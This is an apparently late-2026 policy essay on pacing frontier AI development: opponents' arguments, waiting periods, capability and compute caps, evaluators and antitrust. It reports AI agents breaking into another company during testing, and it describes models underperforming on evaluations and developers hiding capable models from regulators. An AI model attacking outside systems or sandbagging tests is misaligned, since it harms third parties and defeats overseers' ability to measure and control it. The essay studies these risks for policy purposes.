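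The US government's main objection to slowing down is that China could take the lead. Donald Trump told reporters on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also said "we can put guardrails", without giving specifics. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but considered losing the lead to China a threat to national security.

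A lead is valuable if the country with it can control what it has built. Trump assumes that it can, while Amodei and Pachocki doubt it. In a post supporting Amodei that weekend, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Amodei believes that companies could pace themselves together without giving up the American lead. That is possible as long as the delay is shorter than the lead, so a country six months ahead is more likely to keep its lead after a three-month delay than after a two-year one. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would put the American lead at serious risk unless China slowed down as well.

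A pause could also lead to a burst of progress when it ends. A ban on training new models would not stop companies from buying chips or thinking of ideas. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year. After a one-year pause in training, its first new model could use three times as much computing power as the last one, and would include a year's worth of untried ideas. Evaluators would face one large jump instead of the several small ones they might have had, and after another year the best models might be almost as capable as they would have been without the pause.

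This is a better argument against a complete stop than against pacing, which would allow smaller steps to continue. It also assumes that nothing useful happens during the pause. If researchers spent the year on safety, a sudden jump in 2028 could still be less dangerous than gradual progress in 2027.

### Opponents who doubt the danger

Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about AI progress. Someone who expects only better chatbots has no reason to accept a slowdown. In the autumn of 2026, several prominent opponents said they did not believe in the danger, though they differed on what companies should do.

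On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, but offered no argument about the technology itself. His view also requires AI to be powerful enough to decide the competition between nations but never hard to control. Two weeks later, his administration still signed an accord on safety practices with six AI companies.

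David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, does not object to a slowdown. On September 13, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with one, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. But he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, also said that the companies could set their own pace and must be held accountable.

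Product liability gives companies a reason to be careful with what they sell, but less reason to be careful with models they use only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face. And no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Sacks has also attacked the people who issue the warnings. He describes their work as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Even if that were true, it would not show whether the warnings are correct.

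Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at Dreamforce, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety the top priority, but he said it is an engineering problem and companies don't have to give up speed to solve it. He said they can manage the risks with good enough testing and can decline to release a product they have not found safe.

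Cars and aircraft support his argument to some extent, since engineers have made both faster and safer. But his remedy depends on catching problems before release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a pre-release test. A company following his advice would first have to make testing safe, which might require the kind of delay he opposes.

On September 18, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) quoted Huang as wanting AI developed "as fast as we can". He also said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. In the same interview, he said there was zero risk that AI would end the world by 2030. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if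 they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if he thinks losing control is possible but would not end the world. By his August standard, OpenAI was right to pause its training run.

Yann LeCun is the most technically distinguished of these opponents. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and he founded and chairs the AI company AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, October 1, 2026) reports that LeCun considers the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor oversight and design. He called the test environments "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

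OpenAI's own estimates support LeCun's claim about prevention. His claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is weaker. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and some objected or declined for that reason. Even if better engineering would have been enough, the companies' failure to take simple precautions also gives little reason to trust them with stronger systems.

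LeCun also attributes the warnings to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. He calls the movement "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded". Like Sacks's remark about doomers, these comments are about the people giving the warnings rather than their arguments.

LeCun gave a more substantial reason for doubt in Seoul on October 12. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction, because AI advances gradually in many fields and no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He said that today's AI, except in mathematics and software development, reproduces knowledge people already accumulated. He thinks developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

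If progress stays gradual, people will have time to respond to problems as they appear, and much of the case for a slowdown no longer holds. But LeCun's two exceptions matter, because AI research is largely mathematics and software. A system could speed up its successors' development while remaining mediocre at most other things. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, published at least two weeks after he spoke, is some evidence against a steady pace, though not of a sudden leap.

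### What a one-year delay could be worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers helps show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that without a delay, AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If it does not, it will save 10 million lives a year, so in a one-year delay 10 million people would die whom AI could have saved.

Now suppose that a year of safety work lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. One percent of 8 billion is 80 million, so on average the delay prevents 80 million deaths. It also postpones AI's benefits, which costs 10 million lives in the 91% of cases without a catastrophe, or 9.1 million on average. The delay saves 70.9 million lives overall. In general, the lives saved are

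d · N − (1 − p + d) · B

where p is the risk without a delay, d is the fall in that risk, N is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and B is the number of lives AI would save each year.

| Change in risk, from 10% | Deaths in a catastrophe | Lives AI would save each year | Average effect of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | 8 billion | 10 million | 70.9 million saved |
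| Falls by 1 point | 8 billion | 50 million | 34.5 million saved |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 8 billion | 10 million | 1.0 million lost |
| Falls by 1 point | 100 million | 10 million | 8.1 million lost |
| No change | 8 billion | 10 million | 9.0 million lost |
| Rises by 0.1 points | 8 billion | 10 million | 17.0 million lost |

The last row could describe a delay that lets a less careful developer take the lead. The fourth row shows that a delay is much harder to justify if the disaster would kill 100 million people than if it would cause extinction. The calculation counts only people alive now and leaves out economic losses. Counting future generations would make preventing extinction far more valuable.

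The overall level of risk matters less than the public argument suggests. Thomas very roughly estimates a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Starting from that level, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 73.9 million lives, only slightly more than the 70.9 million in the first row. But if the risk is zero, as Huang estimates, there is none to reduce, and any delay is a loss.

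The result depends much more on how much a year of work would lower the risk, an amount Amodei asserts without data. With the first row's other numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but each further year of delay would have to lower the risk by that much again, and would stop doing so once extra time added little to safety research.

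## How would a limit on self-improving AI work?

To limit self-improving AI, a regulator would have to measure progress inside the companies, set a limit, and be able to stop a company that exceeds it. In late 2026, no US or European law did all of this. Most existing rules take effect when a company releases a model, but the company can use the model to build its successor long before releasing it. Amodei's November proposal would move the checks to training and internal use, and add a waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one. Measuring progress is the hardest part, because the available tests are easy to evade or too short for the strongest models.

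### What outsiders would need to see

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. A jump in either figure could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. Companies would also report how they decide to let more staff use a new model, where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee those systems, and what has gone wrong.

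*Measuring AI R&D automation*, which Chan and four co-authors published in March 2026, proposes specific indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions. For example, if salaries fall from half of a company's research budget to a tenth, AI systems may have taken over much of the work. But the company may just be running bigger experiments, so a regulator would need separate figures for the computers that run experiments and those that run AI systems doing research.

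The reports would have to follow a common standard. Anthropic has published the share of work that Claude completes with little supervision, while OpenAI has compared days of work by agents with days of work by people. Nobody can tell from those two figures which company has automated more.

Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability, or above a fixed level of that ability. A rule for the frontier always covers at least one company, even if the best models are harmless. A fixed level avoids this, but it could cover dozens of companies within a year or two as the technology spreads.

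### Gaps in the law on internal use

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But developers make these assessments themselves, and the law does not require them to disclose how much of their research is automated. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act, whose duties for these models mostly begin when a company puts one on the European market.

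Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify what to report. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, identify three causes: the laws are unclear about which internal systems they cover, they provide for checking a system at one moment although companies keep changing it, and regulators depend on companies for information.

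Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it until June to help build its successor, and releases it in July. A regulator who first examines the model in July may find a dangerous fault, but blocking the release would not undo the model's work on its successor.

### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlines a federal law with five elements. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

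- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
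- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would judge whether safety practices are adequate and check that they work as the company describes.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** A model that reached certain capability thresholds could not be trained further or deployed unless its safety and security had improved to match.

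Under the speed limit, even a company with excellent safeguards has to wait until enough time has passed. Pacing depends on evidence instead, so a company could continue at once if it showed that doing so was safe, but might have to stop for years if it could not.

Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but doubts that safety thresholds are the best way to set the pace. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" when the government blocks a model. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Even so, he would rather let the government block models than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

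In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei writes that companies that comply with the rules should still be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. This partly addresses David Sacks's fear that an approval process would replace product liability. Amodei wants both because he argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

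### The waiting period

Under Amodei's speed limit, "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Under Anthropic's own version, the company can't use a model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the first 14 days after training it. Safety and security staff may use the model during that time.

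This wording has several gaps. Companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it, and a company could use an early checkpoint before training officially ends. It could also improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significant", even though ten successive gains of 7% amount to almost a doubling. And a 14-day wait would not delay a company that would have spent three weeks testing a new model before wide internal use anyway.

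annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a design that deals with some of these problems. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters. If anyone changes the parameters, the code no longer matches, so the auditor can tell which checkpoint the company is using without holding a copy. The company may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

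The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers can't avoid the wait by making many small improvements, because the point of comparison changes only when a model completes a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against pausing training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because ideas for better training would accumulate during the pause.

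Making a company wait to use a new model slows its research less than the length of the wait suggests, because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research every d months, and the company always uses a model that is w months old. Its research then runs at 2^(−w/d) times the speed the newest model would allow. The figures below are illustrative.

| Time in which AI doubles research speed | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 60-day wait |
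|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 79% |
| 2 months | 85% | 50% |

The same wait therefore has little effect now but would have much more if progress accelerated. This is why Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland's estimates are similar but not independent, because they come from the same group's modelling. Gould and Bostock point out that the result falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. Amodei would presumably reply that the agency can lengthen the wait and that the law has four other parts.

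Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants companies to release the model to the public first. No model could help to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that a company's testers miss, and companies could not keep their best systems to themselves. But a release would also reach people who want to misuse the model. A company whose safeguards against misuse were not ready would have to keep the model out of its own research, which would slow the company much more than Amodei's rule would.

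### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic has done the reverse of what Patel asks for. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Internal use can continue, so the pause does little to limit self-improvement, although the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

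The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is still dissatisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The delay freed staff for security work, in which Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, though that count doesn't measure their severity.

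Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and that over a hundred more were following, including several of the most senior staff. The most sensitive models now run on restricted groups of computers. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Moving a hundred researchers could matter more if they stay in their new jobs, because it shifts people from making models stronger to making them safer.

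Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that someone who might be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. According to Parekh, Amodei answers that even six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### A cap on capability gains

Chan and colleagues list another kind of speed limit, a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. The following illustrative example uses METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human.

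Suppose the law allows that length to double only once every four months. A developer's best model can complete 40-hour tasks in January. By May the limit is 80 hours, and by September 160. If the developer already has a model that can complete 160-hour tasks in May, it has used eight months' allowance in four and must wait four more months. In general, a developer that goes from length H₀ to length H in t months must wait

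4 · log₂(H / H₀) − t

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

| Length of task in May, from 40 hours in January | Doublings | Further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | None |
| 113 hours | 1.5 | 2 months |
| 160 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 320 hours | 3 | 8 months |

This cap would slow the current pace only moderately. Task length has recently doubled about every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year, and the cap would allow eightfold growth. But if automation cut the doubling time to six weeks, task length would grow about 400-fold in a year without a cap, so the cap would be very strict.

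The law would have to specify what the developer must delay. If it only delays the release, the developer can spend the four months using its 160-hour model to build a 320-hour one. If it forbids using the new model for research, the developer has to use its older model instead. If it forbids training, the developer cannot start a successor.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether unused growth carries over. If it does, a developer could make no progress for a year and then jump eightfold, which the cap should prevent. If each company has its own limit, a rival at 10 hours would need eight months to reach the 40 hours that the leader started with. A common ceiling would let rivals catch up, but it would not stop a weaker company from making a sudden jump.

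The limit also depends on how accurate the measurement is. If evaluators estimate the model's level at 160 hours but the true level could be half or twice that, the correct wait is anywhere from nothing to eight months, and a developer would have good reason to dispute every result.

### How developers could get around it

The simplest way to evade the cap is to leave the strongest model untested. A developer could submit its public model, which completes 80-hour tasks, while its researchers use an internal one that completes 160-hour tasks. The law would therefore have to require tests before internal use, and inspectors would need records of which models the company's staff and agents run. annawang's hashes would help, because finding an unfiled checkpoint in use would be evidence of a violation.

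A developer could also submit the right model and make it score badly. It could train the model to fail the hardest tasks or, more discreetly, give it poor tools and too little time. Hiding a single doubling would save the developer four months. A model might also underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to. Evaluators can look for this by training the model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps, but they need deep access to the model.

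Even if the developer is honest, the test's tasks can be too easy to measure a model. METR's current test stops at 16-hour tasks, so nobody could use it to apply the example's limits of 40, 80 and 160 hours. To measure a 160-hour model, evaluators would need tasks that take a skilled person about four weeks, and would have to pay people to complete them for comparison. Writing new tests could take longer than training new models.

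Finally, a developer could lend its model to a partner that the law does not cover, let the partner's agents run the experiments, and buy the results. A rule that made anyone who used the model for AI research wait would prevent most such arrangements. But a result can be as short as a one-page description of a better training method, which is hard to trace.

### Would a different measure work better?

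Pachocki has proposed a measure that does not run out of tasks. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

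Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains Pachocki's idea that companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which companies rarely do. He values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

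OpenAI's figures show why a limit on self-improving AI might matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If a law had capped the decline at the earlier rate, OpenAI would now reach the yearly limit in about seven weeks.

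However, loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. Drawing on Anthropic's post, Lorica adds that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

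Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself recognises several difficulties. Loss is hard to compare between companies, does not show what a model can do, and misses advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go. The three add that companies could game the measure, for example with a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text that contained the letter, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

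They still think a freeze on perplexity for a few months would be better than nothing and could be part of a good system. A regulator who used both task tests and loss would be harder to fool than one who used either alone. If a company deliberately worsened its model's loss, the model might still do well on the tasks, and if the company hid the model's skill on the tasks, there might still be an unexplained fall in loss.

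### Limits on computers

A regulator could also limit the computing power used for research, without measuring the results. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on improving capabilities with rules that make companies use older or weaker models for research. It judges caps to be about as good or slightly better overall, and a combination to be best. A cap slows research immediately, while requiring older or weaker models has more effect in the long run.

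For example, a company that had to cut capabilities research from 60% of its chips to 20% would immediately have a third as many chips for those experiments. It could not compensate by running millions of artificial researchers, because they would need the same chips. But inspectors would have to tell capabilities research from safety research and customer service, and companies would have an incentive to label capabilities experiments as safety work.

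Data centres are a practical place to check compliance with a limit. Chan and colleagues suggest more oversight of those that run automated AI research, and incident plans agreed in advance with their operators. One option is to pause particular workloads, such as a company's research agents, while its chatbot continues to serve hospitals and schools. Governments would be more willing to order this than to shut down a whole data centre.

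A pause helps only after somebody notices a problem, and OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest requiring companies to run some tests and research systems in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. The agents in the July incident reached other companies through a connection OpenAI had not meant to give them, and a physically separate network would have removed that route. Isolation would not slow self-improvement, because a company could run the whole research loop inside the isolated network. It would also make daily work harder, which would tempt staff to make exceptions.

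Chan and colleagues also mention allowing continued use or development only if a company takes safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research, or gets outside input. These conditions resemble Amodei's fifth principle. Someone would have to judge whether a company had met them.

### Can embedded evaluators enforce a limit?

Embedded evaluators could catch many of these evasions, since they could see which models researchers use and what the chips are doing. Chan and colleagues cite two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks.

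In both precedents, inspectors on site have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years while the damage grew. In 2012, the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of information it gave the examiners.

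These inspectors still have a great advantage over today's AI evaluators because they work for agencies that can order a plant to shut down or a bank to change its practices. METR is a nonprofit that works inside Anthropic because the company lets it. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory and let the government, though not the evaluators, block a model. If the government lacked that power, an evaluator who found a violation could only report it.

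Anthropic, at least, started working with embedded evaluators after Amodei's September essay, he writes, and The Straits Times reports that it agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. METR has shown that it will publish findings a company might not welcome. Its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled led to the ABC News headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from readers.

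METR's other work on Anthropic shows how much an evaluator may be unable to establish. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

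METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Inside access therefore revealed a weakness that outsiders could not have found, but the public cannot check METR's conclusion.

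The review also suggests how Amodei's fifth principle would work in practice. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will fade as they improve, and evaluators do not yet have other methods for showing that they are safe. A regulator who applied the principle strictly would probably have to block much stronger models until better methods existed, while one who accepted a best guess would allow them.

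## Can rival companies and countries slow down together?

Most of the company heads who want a slower pace want their rivals to slow down too, but nothing yet requires anyone to. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and puts no limit on self-improvement. Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The United States and China have agreed only on a channel for handling incidents. A joint slowdown is possible, but it would take either penalties for racing or a good deal of trust, and both depend on rivals being able to see what the others are doing.

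### The competitive trap

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pace or race. The illustrative numbers below show how much each company values the result, with A's value first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

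If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

A penalty for racing can change the result. Let q be the chance that someone detects a company racing, and F the penalty it then pays, on the same scale as the table. The expected penalty is q · F. Against a rival that paces, racing is now worth 4 − q · F, compared with 3 for pacing. Against a rival that races, the two values are 2 − q · F and 1. Pacing is the better choice in both cases if

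q · F > 1

With an even chance of detection, the penalty therefore has to exceed 2.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

Doubling the chance of detection deters violations as much as doubling the penalty, which is a reason to want embedded evaluators even though they cannot fine anyone. Fortune reports a similar view from experts, who think that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the companies want verified, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once.

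The rival can also impose the penalty. Companies face the same choice with each new model, so A can pace until it catches B racing, and race from then on. If δ (delta) is the chance of another round, a company that keeps pacing can expect a total of 3 / (1 − δ), while one that starts racing can expect 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more, so two companies could keep up a slowdown without government involvement if both think another round is at least as likely as not.

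This works less well if cheating is hard to detect. If a company could race unnoticed for two rounds, δ would have to be at least 0.71. If one round of racing could produce a decisive lead, as people who expect an intelligence explosion fear, there might be no later round in which to punish the cheating.

### Where the real situation differs

The table assumes that a company gains by racing alone, but managers who believe that racing could end in catastrophe may see it differently. Suppose the danger leads A's managers to value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. They would then rather pace if B paces (3 against 2.5), but would still race if B races (2 against 1). If B's managers think the same way, each company will pace if it is confident that the other will, so no penalty is needed. John Schulman's hope that the employees' statement would create "common knowledge" makes most sense in this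 version of the game.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions fit this version slightly better. Both delayed some training without a binding promise from anyone else, which the first table would not predict. But the delays were short, and a company may accept a small loss to protect its reputation or because its staff demand it.

There are also more than two companies. If a company has five rivals, and each is 90% likely to keep pacing, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). Some companies also disagree about the danger, and a company that sees no danger has no reason to value racing alone at less than 4.

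Investors can make pacing less attractive. If the market's reaction lowers the value of pacing by 0.5, whatever the rival does, the expected penalty for racing has to exceed 1.5 instead of 1. Martin noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that the market's reaction gave them a strong incentive not to slow down, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

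*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic listed its shares in November, but Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay means OpenAI doesn't have a daily share price to worry about, but it still faces pressure from investors, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

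Investors could also press companies to slow down. A serious incident can lead to lawsuits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a Californian computer crime law. If shareholders came to expect large losses from such lawsuits, pacing would look cheaper. However, these lawsuits come only after harm has occurred, so a company that raced without causing an incident would pay nothing.

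### What antitrust law allows

Rival companies could agree to slow down together, but the law limits agreements to compete less. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most others, they weigh the benefits against the harms.

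If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no stronger model for six months, their customers would have to keep using older models, and the companies would have less reason to cut prices. A court might see this as a limit on output. It might instead treat the agreement as one about research and weigh its effects, but then the companies would have to show benefits that the law recognises.

Courts may not accept safety as a justification for an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress. Advocates of a coordinated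 AI slowdown make an uncomfortably similar argument, that competition pushes companies into taking dangerous risks.

Rival companies that agree to hold back a technology can break competition law. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. Those agreements left the public with dirtier air, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would be meant to protect people. A prosecutor might take that into account, but in the US private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses.

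AI companies can still do a good deal together without an exemption:

- Each company can slow down by its own decision, even if it expects others to follow.
- Companies can usually share information about security flaws, incidents and test methods, provided they keep prices and product plans out of it.
- They can write technical safety standards through an open process, as other industries do.
- They can jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

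An offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, treats an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after the chief executive used a call with investors to signal the terms on which the company would stop competing for a rival's customers. That case was about prices and customers, and a public essay about safety is very different, though Anthropic now holds calls with investors too.

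A law that applied directly to every company would avoid the problem. If Congress required each company to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the companies would not need to agree with each other. They need an exemption mainly for the period before such a law exists, or for details that change too fast for legislation.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a model for shielding coordination between rival AI companies from antitrust claims. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under them. In 2020, the government used it to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Before an agreement can take effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings,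 the government keeps records, the antitrust agencies monitor what happens, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

An exemption for pacing would need similar conditions and some of its own. It would have to list what companies may discuss, such as waiting periods, safety thresholds and the timing of training runs, and exclude prices, customers and wages. The date of a rival's next training run is commercially valuable, so companies should give such information to an independent body rather than to each other. The exemption would have to cover state law and private lawsuits, or companies would still be afraid to use it. It would also need to give smaller developers a say, so that the largest companies could not set terms that suit only themselves. A US exemption would not protect companies from European law.

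### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29 is the broadest the American companies have made. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

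The accord runs to a single page plus signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

- **Internal controls.** Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during both training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
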